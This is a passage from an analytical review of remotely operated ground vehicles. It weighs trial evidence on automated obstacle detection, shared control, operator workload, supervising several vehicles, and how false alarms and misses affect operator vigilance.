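Participants were also somewhat more likely to identify the hazard when they had boxes. In separate analyses of each hazard type, the gain was significant only for clues that something might happen, such as an unattended pushchair by the road, and not for people who stepped out suddenly. This suggests that the boxes helped less with seeing an object than with understanding why it mattered. However, six participants found the boxes on objects like the pushchair misleading.

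Srinivasan and colleagues could not measure collisions or speed because the participants could not change what happened in the recorded video. For a UGV, the result supports marking a detected ditch on the driver's display to make the hazard easier to interpret, but it does not show that the driver would stop in time.

### More speed

Some assistance makes vehicles faster. *Guidance Point Generation-Based Cooperative UGV Teleoperation in Unstructured Environment* describes a semi-desert trial in China in which operators either steered by hand or tapped one of several suggested paths on a touch screen for the vehicle to follow. With the suggested paths, average speeds on the three routes rose from 20.9 to 22.5 km/h, from 27.1 to 28.1 km/h and from 29.4 to 31.5 km/h. Operators were faster with the suggested paths in 10 of the 12 comparisons between the same operator's runs on the same route.

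The researchers attributed the gain to steadier control. Drivers who steered by hand slowed for bends because of the limited camera view and the delay, while the on-board software could hold a higher speed. The vehicle's turn rate varied less with the software on two of the routes and slightly more on the third.

In each mode, the vehicle drove about 43 km without falling into a pit or hitting a mound. That distance is too short to establish how safe either mode is, because the result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with as many as seven serious accidents per 100 km. The researchers also acknowledge that their software did not check whether the path it generated crossed an obstacle on its own map, and that this could cause a collision in extreme cases. The operator's judgement may therefore have mattered a great deal, even though the operator no longer steered.

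*Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) describes experiments at the Idaho National Laboratory on whether the person or the robot should take the lead. The experiments compared two modes. In "safe mode" the person drives, and the robot slows down near an obstacle and stops about 5 cm short of it. In "shared mode" the robot finds its own way and the person redirects it when necessary. The software could prevent collisions in both modes, so the experiments provide no comparison with unaided drivers.

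In one experiment, 107 visitors to a science exposition, with an average age of 14, each had a minute to find up to five objects. They found 2.87 on average in shared mode and 2.35 in safe mode. In a later experiment, 20 teams of six had to find three mannequins in a maze. They took 467 seconds on average in shared mode and 641 seconds in safe mode.

The teams also made fewer errors in shared mode, 16.8 per run compared with 25.1 in safe mode. An error was an attempt to drive in a direction the robot had already blocked, which made the joystick vibrate. Most of the reduction seems to come from finishing sooner, since the error rates were similar, at about 2.2 per minute in shared mode and 2.3 in safe mode. These errors are not a reliable substitute for collisions, because a driver who knows the robot will stop may push towards a wall more readily than one who would be responsible for the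 damage.

Another Idaho experiment, with 64 visitors, kept the robot in safe mode and changed only the display. People who saw a three-dimensional map averaged 11.0 blocked commands in three minutes, compared with 14.3 for those who saw video. Both groups explored about as much of the maze. The display alone can therefore change how often people give commands that would drive the robot into an obstacle.

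Bruemmer and colleagues also describe struggles over control. An earlier version of the robot began freeing itself from tight spots without warning, which confused some users and led them to fight it for control, so the developers made it request permission first. In the maze, some drivers refused to turn when teammates told them to, because they thought it better to let the robot choose the path. The researchers did not measure how common this was, but it is an early sign of the reliance that could make operators less effective as a backup.

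### Robots with and without a person

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) compares autonomous robots with and without an operator directing them. It analyses 16 search missions modelled on a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Four were earlier runs in caves. The other 12 formed a controlled experiment at a test site in Brisbane, where three or four ground robots looked for objects such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin. Each of two expert operators could redirect or drive the robots in half of the missions, but could only confirm the objects that the robots reported in the other half.

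The teams with an active operator found 90 of 96 objects, and the robots on their own found 81. The teams also covered about 11 percent more ground. They had one safety-related event per 563 minutes of robot time, compared with one per 371 minutes for the robots alone. The researchers describe this as a 34 percent reduction.

That reduction is based on five events, two with an active operator and three without. This is as even as a split of five can be, so the figures give no real evidence of a difference in safety. The events also varied. Without an active operator, one robot got caught on equipment, another fell, and a third pulled on temporary fencing. When an operator was active, a safety observer stopped one robot as a precaution on a steep ramp, and another robot fell into a ditch.

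The ditch shows that an operator does not reliably compensate for a robot's blind spots, particularly when supervising several robots. Interventions can also cause damage. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators lost confidence in the autonomy, took manual control and rolled the robots over. After watching the autonomous missions, the operators said they would intervene less in future.

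Robinson and colleagues did not test a purely manual mode, and operators drove by hand for only about two minutes of a half-hour mission. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether autonomous robots still need a person, but not about whether automated detection improves on a remote driver.

### Comparing the results

Seven of the trials compared some form of automated help with driving by hand on the same course:

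| Vehicle | What the automation did | Collisions with automation | Time or speed with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility vehicle among barrels (Anderson) | Corrected the steering | 78% fewer | 26% faster |
| Office telepresence robot | Redirected or stopped the robot | 69% fewer | 48% more time |
| Mobile robot with sensory aids | Gave the driver extra information | 60–73% fewer | 17–23% less time |
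| Four-legged robot | Added its own commands to the driver's | None in either mode | No significant difference |
| Off-road vehicle in China | Followed a path the operator chose | No serious accidents in either mode | 4–8% faster |
| Army desert vehicle | Drove itself between interventions | Not published | 42–47% more time |
| Small tracked robot | Drove to points the user chose | Not published | No saving |

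Collisions fell in all three trials that had collisions to compare. In two of these, drivers also went faster, so caution cannot explain the whole effect. Assistance that steers the vehicle or informs the driver seems to save time, while assistance that stops the vehicle from moving, or has to return control to a person, tends to add time. With so few trials, this pattern may not be reliable.

Taken together, these trials probably give too favourable a picture of automated obstacle detection. In most of them, the researchers tested a system they had built themselves, on obstacles that suited its sensors. A team whose system made drivers collide more often would also have had less reason to publish.

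The trials with the clearest results least resemble field use. Only Anderson's trial used a full-sized vehicle outdoors and showed fewer collisions. The Army and Chinese trials had more realistic ground and distances, but one has no published collision counts and the other had no accidents to compare.

### Surprise and sample size

In every trial with a manual baseline, the drivers had reason to expect obstacles. The Chinese operators had practised at the site and previewed the routes on a digital map. The soldiers at Fort Bliss knew the planned route and had to watch for cones. The telepresence drivers went around the same room twice, on an obvious obstacle course.

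Drivers in this position keep looking, so they will notice many obstacles that the detector misses. This makes the combined system look better than it would on a long, empty route. But drivers without a detector are also unusually alert, so they miss few obstacles and the detector has less to add. The bias could therefore go either way, and more trials of the same kind would not remove it.

Moving the obstacles between runs is only a partial solution, because drivers still know that an obstacle is coming even if they don't know where. In *A Study of Shared-Control with Force Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* (2022), five people drove a wheeled humanoid robot on maps they knew, and then seven people drove it on maps with randomly placed obstacles. The researchers expected drivers to depend more on the robot's help when they did not know the map.

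A trial with real surprises would need many more people. Suppose a driver alone misses a share p₁ of obstacles, and a driver with a detector misses p₂. To have an 80 percent chance of finding the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent encounters with an obstacle. The miss rates of 6 and 20 percent used earlier for the operator and the detector give these numbers:

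| Situation | Driver alone misses | Driver with detector misses | Encounters needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 6% | 1.2% | about 230 |
| Both tend to miss pits | 6% | 3.6% | about 1,240 |

After the first hidden ditch, a driver will expect another, so each person can perhaps be surprised only once. A trial would then need about 460 people in the easier case and almost 2,500 in the harder one. Takayama and colleagues had 24 participants, and the Army had 13. If drivers missed 25 percent of obstacles, as they did in the Sandia test, and a detector cut that to 5 percent, fewer than 50 people per group would be enough. The telepresence drivers took part over the web from home, in runs of two or three minutes, so a trial with several hundred people and one real ditch each would be laborious but feasible.

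## How workload weakens the operator as a backup

Most of the drivers in those trials had little to do except drive. In the field, a UGV operator may also be answering the radio, watching for enemy soldiers or supervising a second vehicle. Someone that busy is less likely to catch what the detector misses, so the fourth premise becomes doubtful. But extra work also distracts manual drivers, who have no detector to help them. Workload therefore threatens the safety gain mainly when the operator of an automated vehicle takes on duties a manual driver would not have.

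### Why automation concentrates the work

A manual driver's workload is fairly steady. Someone supervising a self-driving vehicle has little to do until the software encounters a problem it can't solve, and then has to solve it. Before steering, the supervisor may have to open the camera view and work out which way the vehicle is facing and what is blocking it.

In their NASA review *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017) point out that automation also creates work, because someone has to monitor it and deal with its failures. Moving between low and high workload can itself add short bursts of work.

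In *An Evaluation of Operator Workload, During Partially-Autonomous Vehicle Operations*, Schipani measured this pattern in US Army field tests more than 20 years ago. The vehicle weighed about 1.6 tonnes and drove itself along planned routes. It signalled for help if, for example, it had backed up three times without finding a way past an obstacle. The operator, who sat in another vehicle, then opened a video window and steered with a joystick.

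Over 646 runs, the vehicle crossed about 94.5 percent of the terrain unaided. Operators intervened 331 times, or about once every two runs, and rated their workload from 0 to 10:

| Test site | Runs | Interventions | Workload during interventions | Workload otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, Utah | 177 | 48 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Woodland, Pennsylvania | 181 | 177 | 7.75 | 2.4 |
| Urban area, Pennsylvania | 288 | 106 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
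| All sites | 646 | 331 | 6.55 | 1.97 |

The overall average workload rating was 3.26, which is probably inflated because operators gave ratings more often during interventions. If the vehicle needed help 5.5 percent of the time, the average weighted by time would be about 2.2. During interventions, workload was more than three times as high as at other times, and time pressure was the largest part of it. A planner who saw only the 2.2 average might therefore overestimate the operator's capacity for a second job.

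The planner might also misjudge which routes are easy. In the woodland tests, operators intervened 110 times on the course that military experts had rated easier and 67 times on the one rated harder. Rain and unexpected snow had made the vehicle slip on the course rated easier.

Two civilian technicians supplied the main data. One had about a year's experience of driving UGVs remotely and the other about three weeks, so the results may not apply to other operators, however many runs the two completed. If they did not answer a request to rate their workload while steering, the experimenters recorded the maximum, which may exaggerate the contrast. On the other hand, a soldier would probably have more to do than the technicians, who had no other duties and had a safety crew following the vehicle, ready to stop it.

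Schipani reports no count of missed obstacles or collisions. The tests therefore show when the operators' workload rose, but not whether it made them worse at avoiding obstacles.

### What extra tasks do to the driving

Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) counted collisions in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*. In their experiment, 23 people took a simulated robot through a maze and back. Twice in each run, they also had to judge whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were identical or mirror images. The experimenters told them to prioritize this task over driving. Each person completed one run by joystick, one in which they clicked on destinations and the robot drove itself, and one in which they could switch between the two.

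| Control | Collisions per run | Time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 2.43 | 430 s | 47.8 |
| Robot drives to chosen points | 0.61 | 484 s | 35.2 |
| Operator switches between them | 0.57 | 414 s | 41.4 |

Most collisions under joystick control happened when people tried to drive and do the shape task at the same time. A robot that avoids obstacles by itself is useful to someone doing both.

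The experimenters also disrupted the robot's laser sensor twice in each run, but never during the shape task, so the operator was free whenever the software was impaired. The experiment therefore did not test the case where the fourth premise matters most, when the software fails while the operator is busy.

In *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaissance Mission*, Chen, Drexler and colleagues had 64 students control a simulated ground robot from a crew station like one inside an Army vehicle. As extra work, some students responded to radio call signs, some reset gauges that drifted out of range, and some did both. Everyone drove by joystick in two missions and let the robot follow a planned route in two others. In half of the missions, software scanned the checkpoints and listed the people it found.

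The detection task concerned targets, meaning soldiers on foot, and not obstacles. These are the average shares of targets that participants identified at the checkpoints:

| | With target-finding software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Listening for call signs | 90% | 82% |
| No listening task | 86% | 89% |

Listening seems to have made people worse at searching only when they searched without help. The gauges had no significant effect. If the same applies to obstacles, extra work would do the most harm when the detector misses one, because the operator must then find it without help.

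Driving by joystick raised the students' average workload from about 51 to 59 out of 100, and they answered questions about the situation less accurately. But the soldiers at Fort Bliss were no more aware of their situation when their vehicle drove itself. The difference may be because the students' robot seems to have followed its route without needing to be rescued.

Automation also suited some people better than others. Participants who rated themselves good at controlling their attention spotted more threats along the route when they drove by joystick, while those who rated themselves poor at it spotted more when the robot drove itself.

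Helping a vehicle can distract an operator from other tasks. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, had 16 people supervise a simulated aircraft and ground vehicle while answering radio messages. The ground vehicle stopped seven times in five minutes, four of them at obstacles such as logs and ditches. It then waited for the operator to tell it to continue or take another route. Participants also had to press a key whenever an icon moved on a map. They noticed 35 percent of the moves while they were working with the aircraft, but only 13 percent during ground-vehicle stops.

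When the aircraft had many targets to identify, a harder radio task also increased the time people took to deal with a stop, from 3.8 to 5.9 seconds. The delay did no harm because the vehicle was standing still, but a vehicle moving at 18 km/h would have travelled another 10 m in the extra 2.1 seconds.

Some operators may have to watch both ground vehicles and drones. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a simulation with 18 people. Participants watched a self-driving ground vehicle or a drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it, then reported where the threats had come from. With screens alone, they rated their workload 4.7 out of 10 for the ground vehicle and 5.4 for the drone. Their combined awareness score was lower for the drone, at 16.0 compared with 21.3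 for the ground vehicle.

This suggests that a drone would be the more demanding addition to a UGV operator's job, although no participant monitored both at once. Threats to the drone could also come from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions on one level for the ground vehicle. A sound announced every encounter and participants had unlimited time to answer, so the study does not show whether they would have reacted in time. Wang and colleagues also give no figures for how accurately participants located the threats, and the awareness scores are participants' ratings of themselves.

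### One person and several vehicles

If a vehicle needs help only now and then, it is tempting to give its operator several. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, estimate the largest number that one person can manage as

maximum vehicles = NT / IT + 1

where NT, the neglect time, is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and IT, the interaction time, is how long the operator needs to restore it. Interaction time includes the moments that the operator spends working out what the vehicle is doing.

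In a simulation with 40 students, robots that followed a series of waypoints still performed at about 40 percent of capacity after 30 seconds without the operator's attention. The performance of robots that needed a joystick or an instruction at each junction had fallen to almost zero. The simulation measured performance as progress towards a goal, so a robot could score well while driving dangerously.

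If the Army vehicle needed help 5.5 percent of the time, the formula would allow 94.5/5.5 + 1, or about 18 vehicles per operator. The operator would go from one intervention to the next without a break, while nobody watched the other 17.

Averages like this also don't show when robots are queuing for help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that helping ten robots as they learn to handle objects would take between 8.5 and 31 percent of one person's time, depending on the task. The researchers caution that these figures set no upper limit on how many robots call for help at once or how long they wait.

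A small example shows how a queue builds up. Suppose that each vehicle drives itself for 9 minutes on average and then stops for help that takes 1 minute on average, with both times varying randomly (following exponential distributions). With two vehicles, when one asks for help, there is a 10 percent chance that the operator is already helping the other. With N vehicles, the share of time that the operator spends helping is

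B(N) = 1 − 1/S(N), where S(0) = 1 and S(N) = 1 + N × r × S(N − 1)

and r is the average help time divided by the average driving time, here 1/9. The share of requests that have to wait is B(N − 1), because a vehicle waits when the operator is busy with one of the others.

| Vehicles | Operator's time spent helping | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 6 s |
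| 3 | 29% | 20% | 13 s |
| 5 | 48% | 39% | 31 s |
| 10 | 83% | 78% | 121 s |

Ten vehicles is the most that the neglect-time formula would allow. By then, the average wait is twice as long as the help itself.

Switching between vehicles makes the queue longer. If the operator needs an extra 15 seconds to get their bearings at the start of each intervention, the average wait with five vehicles rises from 31 to 50 seconds. The operator may also make more mistakes. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites earlier research in which switching between tasks increased errors as well as delays.

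The example assumes that vehicles run into trouble independently, but rain or dust can affect every vehicle in an area at once. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had a similar effect on robotaxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights in one day, but a surge of requests for human confirmation created a backlog, so some cars waited longer for an answer and added to the congestion. SFCTA, the local transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services during the disruption, and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes.

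Between interventions, operators with several vehicles have to divide their attention. In *HORUS* (2025), people who steered a team of robots by hand often concentrated on one robot at a time. Those with a mixed-reality display of the whole team tended to send the robots to search different areas, but their overall workload was almost the same (2.43 versus 2.48 on a scale from 1 to 5). Parasuraman and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators found fewer targets and were less likely to finish on time with three vehicles than with one.

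Watching several vehicles can work at low speed. On the simulated fence patrol, soldiers missed only 4 percent of obstacles across five vehicles moving at 7 km/h. Suppose that an obstacle becomes noticeable 17 m away, the average distance in the Sandia test, and that the vehicle starts braking at 3 m/s² 2 seconds after the operator looks at its screen. To stop the vehicle before it reaches the obstacle, the operator has about 6 seconds to look at the right screen at 7 km/h, but little more than half a second at 18 km/h.

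### How well the remedies work

Designers have tried giving operators more help when they are struggling. In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had 16 new participants do the same jobs, sometimes with software that identified targets in the aircraft's video. In some missions, the software always came on halfway through. In others, it came on at that point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far. These are the results for the second half of the missions, with workload ratings for the mission as a whole:

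| Help with targets | Map changes noticed | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 42.5 |
| Always on from halfway | 42.9% | 32.5 |
| On from halfway if needed | 57.8% | 23.8 |

When the software took over one task, participants clearly had more attention for another. The 15-percentage-point advantage of the adaptive version over the fixed one is harder to explain. Participants qualified for help in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so they nearly always got the same software at the same moment as in the fixed version. Tailoring the help to each person can hardly account for the difference.

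Neither version changed how well participants dealt with the ground vehicle when it stopped. For a UGV, the experiment supports taking side tasks away from a busy operator, but it does not show that the operator would then notice more obstacles.

Another approach is to let control pass between the person and the robot. In the maze experiment by Chiou and colleagues, operators who could switch had about as few collisions as when the robot drove, and they finished 70 seconds sooner. This depends on the operator realising that they need to hand over, which an overloaded operator may not do.

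Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, therefore let the software, as well as the operator, switch who is driving. Their system, EMICS, compares the robot's progress towards its goal with the progress a path planner predicts, and can make the switch if the robot falls too far behind.

The researchers first tested EMICS on 16 of the people from the maze experiment. With EMICS, participants finished in 374 seconds on average, compared with 418 when only they could switch, and rated their workload 33 instead of 44. The number of collisions did not differ significantly. The comparison is biased towards EMICS because the runs without it came from the original experiment seven months earlier, so participants had already practised the course and the shape task when they used EMICS.

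The advantage disappeared when 12 people drove a real robot through offices and a corridor to look for mock casualties and hazard signs. They took 350 seconds with EMICS, 328 seconds when only they could switch control modes, and 366 seconds by joystick. The difference between EMICS and operator-only switching was not significant, and there were too few collisions to compare.

In this second test, if a driver moved closer to read a sign or struggled through a narrow gap, EMICS detected a lack of progress and took over, and the driver then took control back. The number of switches rose from 9 to 15 per run. Chiou and colleagues note that a takeover in the middle of a manoeuvre could cause a collision. A system designed to relieve a busy operator can therefore add to their workload.

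Touch cues might get an operator's attention without giving them more to look at. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, a vest vibrated at a point matching the direction of each approaching vehicle. For the ground vehicle, average awareness scores were 21.3 with screens alone, 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with both. Workload hardly changed, at 4.7, 4.6 and 4.8. Wang and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which adding touch cues helped most when workload was high.

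Across both vehicles, people rated themselves significantly more aware with the vest alone and the screens off than when they could see. This result is a reason for caution about the scores. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which ratings of this kind were more closely related to operators' confidence than to what they knew.

The vest also signalled every threat correctly. A vest in real use could vibrate only for obstacles the detector had found. It would help the operator respond to alarms and might leave them more time to watch the video, but it would not warn them of obstacles the detector missed, which they would have to find alone.

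### When workload cancels the gain

No experiment has found the point at which workload cancels the safety gain. Designers also cannot simply set a maximum workload score, because Hooey and colleagues point out that it is still hard to define objectively where overload begins. It is easier to calculate what fraction of the time an operator can safely be busy with something else.

Take the earlier operator, who misses 6 percent of obstacles unaided, and the detector that misses 20 percent. They break even with manual driving when the operator misses 30 percent of the obstacles that the detector misses. Suppose the operator sees no obstacles while busy elsewhere and otherwise watches as carefully as a manual driver. If b is the share of driving time spent busy, the break-even point is

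b + (1 − b) × 0.06 = 0.30

which makes b about 26 percent. If the operator and detector both tend to miss pits, as in the earlier example, the operator misses 18 percent of the detector's misses even while watching. The limit then falls to about 15 percent.

These limits apply only to duties that a manual driver would not have. If both operators have to answer the same radio calls, the manual driver also misses obstacles during the calls and has no detector to catch them. The assisted vehicle remains safer however long the calls last, provided its operator watches as carefully as the manual driver between calls.

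Supervising extra vehicles is the clearest case of added duties. The next table uses the same queue, in which each vehicle needs a minute of help after about 9 minutes of driving. The assumptions are that the operator does not see the other vehicles while helping one, that the operator otherwise watches every vehicle as well as a manual driver watches one, and that errors are independent, as in the simplest earlier example.

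| Vehicles per operator | Combined miss rate if the detector misses 20% | Combined miss rate if the detector misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 7.9% |

With one manual driver per vehicle, the miss rate would be 6 percent. An operator with the weaker detector can supervise up to three vehicles and stay below that rate, or only two if the operator and detector both tend to miss pits. With the better detector and independent errors, the limit is seven.

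The limit rises when vehicles need less help, but by less than the neglect-time formula suggests. If each vehicle needed help 5.5 percent of the time, the limit with the weaker detector and independent errors would be five vehicles, compared with 18 by the formula. Even five is probably too many at higher speeds, when an operator has only a moment to look at the right screen. The calculation assumes that operators keep watching when they have nothing else to do, which is doubtful during long quiet periods.

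## How misses and false alarms change what operators do

Even an operator with one vehicle and no other duties may fail to catch what the detector misses. Operators learn from driving how often an alarm is false and how rarely anything goes wrong when there is no alarm, and they adjust how closely they watch. The fourth premise therefore depends on the kinds of errors the detector makes as well as on how busy the operator is.

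### Why most alarms are false

Obstacles are rare on most routes, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a UGV drives over 10,000 stretches of path, and 10 of them contain an obstacle. The detector flags 90 percent of the obstacles and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clear stretches:

true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only 9 of the 109 alarms, or about one in 12, are true. An operator who misses 6 percent of obstacles unaided would have seen about 8.5 of the 9 real obstacles anyway, if the errors are independent. Roughly one alarm in 200 therefore warns of a real obstacle that the operator would have missed, so an operator who ignored every alarm would seldom miss an obstacle as a result.

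The operator can trust the detector's silence far more than its alarms. The detector gives no alarm on about 9,891 stretches, and only one of them contains an obstacle. If each stretch is 10 m long and the vehicle moves at 18 km/h, the whole drive takes about five and a half hours, with one missed obstacle and an alarm every three minutes on average.

False alarms mainly reduce compliance (acting on alarms), while rare misses encourage reliance (assuming the path is clear when no alarm sounds). An operator who ignores every alarm but keeps watching the track loses only the detector's help, whereas too much reliance can make the vehicle less safe. This detector misses 10 percent of obstacles, so by the earlier break-even calculation, the vehicle does worse than under manual driving if the operator overlooks more than 60 percent of the obstacles the detector misses.

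Researchers disagree about how separate compliance and reliance are. Chen (2009), in *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, cites work in which false alarms reduced only compliance and misses reduced only reliance, but also a 2007 experiment in which false alarms reduced both, apparently because people lost trust in the whole system. For a UGV, some loss of reliance might be useful. An operator who doesn't trust the system to detect every obstacle has less time for other work but keeps watching for ditches.

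### Aids that give false alarms and aids that miss

Chen and Terrence (2008) directly compared misses and false alarms in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*. Their aids alerted people to targets (enemy soldiers on foot) rather than obstacles, so the experiment is evidence about how people respond to alarms, not about collisions.

Twenty-four students each acted as the gunner of a simulated Army vehicle while looking after a ground robot and answering spoken questions. Ten enemy soldiers and ten civilians stood along each 15-minute route. When a detection aid detected an enemy, a belt vibrated on the side facing the target and an icon showed the direction.

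For half of the students, the aid cued all ten enemies but also gave eight false alarms. For the others, it gave no false alarms but cued only two of the ten enemies. Both aids were right in 12 cases out of 20, or 60 percent. Chen writes that the low reliability was deliberate, to see whether a heavy workload would amplify the effects. Neither aid ever cued civilians, whom the students had to find and report by themselves. These are the average shares that they found:

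| Task with the robot | Enemies, aid with false alarms | Enemies, aid with misses | Civilians, aid with false alarms | Civilians, aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching its video | 78% | 61% | 33% | 58% |
| Watching its video and examining still images | 55% | 53% | 44% | 47% |
| Driving it by joystick | 64% | 50% | 32% | 41% |

Students whose aid gave false alarms found between 55 and 78 percent of the enemies, although the aid had cued every one. In an earlier experiment with an aid that made no errors, people found more than 84 percent. The students probably found fewer partly because they ignored alarms, though the experiments had different participants.

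Students whose aid missed most enemies did not rely on it completely. Even if they found both enemies it cued, they must also have found about three of the other eight when driving by joystick and about four when only watching video. When they had to drive, which is the situation that matters most for a UGV, they still overlooked at least half of the enemies the aid missed.

The overall difference between the aids was not significant in the original analysis. It became significant when Chen combined the results with those from the error-free aid, and it favoured the aid with false alarms.

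The effects of misses and false alarms varied with how well the students thought they could concentrate and switch between tasks, which they rated in a questionnaire before the experiment. Those who rated their attention control as poor did better with the aid that gave false alarms. They seem to have followed its cues closely, and found about as many enemies as people with the error-free aid. With the aid that missed enemies, they were too ready to assume that no alert meant no enemy, and did badly. They also found fewer enemies when they had to drive the robot than when they only watched its video.

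People who rated their attention control as good seem to have ignored many of the cues from the aid that gave false alarms. With the aid that missed enemies, they found more enemies than it cued. The 2008 report describes them as performing better with that aid, while Chen's 2009 account says they did about equally well with both. Splitting 24 people by aid and attention control leaves only about six per group, so even the direction of this effect is uncertain.

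The two attention groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted the aid, so a trust questionnaire might not identify the operators who have stopped checking.

Attention control is also a weak basis for choosing who should supervise a UGV. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013), software helped people plan the route of a simulated convoy, and only those with good attention control benefited from more autonomy. Results from the earlier reconnaissance simulation with 64 students suggested the opposite.

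An error-free aid can also narrow what people look for. In Chen's experiment with such an aid, 20 students found 45 percent of the civilians without it but only 28 percent with it. The aid drew their eyes to the enemies and let them spend the rest of their time on the robot. By analogy, an operator whose detector finds every rock could become more likely to miss a ditch.

### Watching a vehicle that drives itself

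People also get worse at watching over time, even when they have no other task. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked participants to watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car, and the participants detected fewer hazards as the drive went on. A UGV operator may have to watch for much longer, with a poorer view and without the fear of being hurt in a crash.

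In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Haptic Shared Control in Deep Sea Mining*, Wang (2014) tested a task closer to remote driving. Twelve students drove a simulated 16-tonne tracked vehicle along the seabed at up to 1 metre per second. They had to follow a marked path and avoid 12 ditches, each of which appeared on screen about 7 seconds before the vehicle would reach it. Every four seconds, they also had to judge how many markers on a second screen lay inside a circle.

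Each student completed the course in three modes:

- steering by hand, with one lever for each track
- shared control, in which the levers pushed back to guide the student's hands along the path
- supervisory control, in which the vehicle steered itself until the student pulled back a lever

The software could not avoid ditches in any mode, so only the operator could deal with them. Wang told the students about this limitation.

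Automation made routine driving more accurate. Between ditches, the vehicle's typical distance from the path was 0.45 m when students steered by hand and 0.22 m when it steered itself. But the students responded to ditches more slowly when supervising, taking 1.55 seconds on average instead of 1.27. In the extra 0.28 seconds, a slow crawler would travel less than 30 cm, but a UGV at 18 km/h would travel 1.4 m.

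The delay did not clearly cause more collisions. Students hit 15 percent of the ditches when steering by hand and 19 percent when supervising, but the difference was not significant. They failed to react to one of the 144 ditches when steering by hand and to none when supervising. In most collisions, they reacted in time but then steered badly.

This is more favorable to the fourth premise than the slower reactions suggest, but a ditch appeared about every 90 seconds, so the students had little time to grow complacent. Wang expects vigilance to suffer more when people need to intervene less often.

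The thesis also tested recovery from a rarer failure. Near the end of the course, the left track lost 20 percent of its grip and the right track 40 percent, and the software could not correct the slide. Wang compared only each student's first encounter with this slip, which left four students per mode. The vehicle drifted significantly further off the path for students who had been supervising than for those who had been steering by hand.

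The students had practised one slip during training, so another was not a complete surprise. They may have reacted late because their attention had moved to the markers. Between ditches, they judged the markers more accurately when the vehicle steered itself (90 percent correct) than when they steered by hand (84 percent).

Giving the operator part of the steering may help. Students using shared control seemed to recover from the slip better than those who had been supervising, although the difference was not significant (p = 0.089). Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) found in *Design of Automation for Telerobots* that operators recovered best from failures when a telerobot had an intermediate level of automation.

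However, students using shared control hit 26 percent of the ditches, the highest rate of the three modes, though again the differences were not significant. The levers kept pushing them back towards the path while they tried to steer around a ditch. They also drove more slowly in this mode, and because the simulator set the warning by time rather than distance, each ditch appeared closer to the vehicle, leaving less room to turn. Shared control might do better if the guidance gave way as soon as the operator resisted it.

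### Taking over without needing to

Operators can also intervene too often. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) studied how people respond when two sources of information disagree. Thirty-three people watched simulated video from a UGV and from a drone flying about 10 seconds ahead of it. The UGV stopped at narrow gaps beside a truck or piles of logs. In one of two missions, it then prompted the participant to either let it continue or take control.

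In the trials that Andersson and Othman analysed, the UGV's camera always correctly showed a clear path. The drone's earlier picture showed either the same clear path or the truck or logs blocking it. A conflicting picture was therefore equivalent to a false alarm.

Participants took over in 31.8 percent of the trials with a conflicting picture and in 7.6 percent of those without one, when taking over was unnecessary. They did not take significantly longer to decide when the pictures conflicted.

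Participants dismissed the drone's false warnings about two thirds of the time. That habit would be dangerous if the drone had detected a ditch that the UGV's camera could not show. The experiment also included trials with a real obstacle, but Andersson and Othman left them out of the analysis, so the results do not show whether participants also dismissed true warnings. Neither choice had consequences in the experiment, because the UGV waited for an answer and nobody had to drive it after taking over.

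Although the drone view sometimes showed false pictures, only three participants said they would rather have gone without it. Many valued it for planning ahead. Some said they became warier after its first mistake, and at least one began looking at it mainly to check whether it was right. People may therefore want to keep a source they distrust because it still helps them prepare, so designers cannot assume that operators who like having it will act on its warnings.

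Operators seem to need experience to know when to leave a robot alone. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnel systems. In each run, they could intervene once by giving the robot a point to drive to. The researchers had built in a failure, such as getting stuck in a narrow tunnel, and later simulated what the robot would have done after each intervention.

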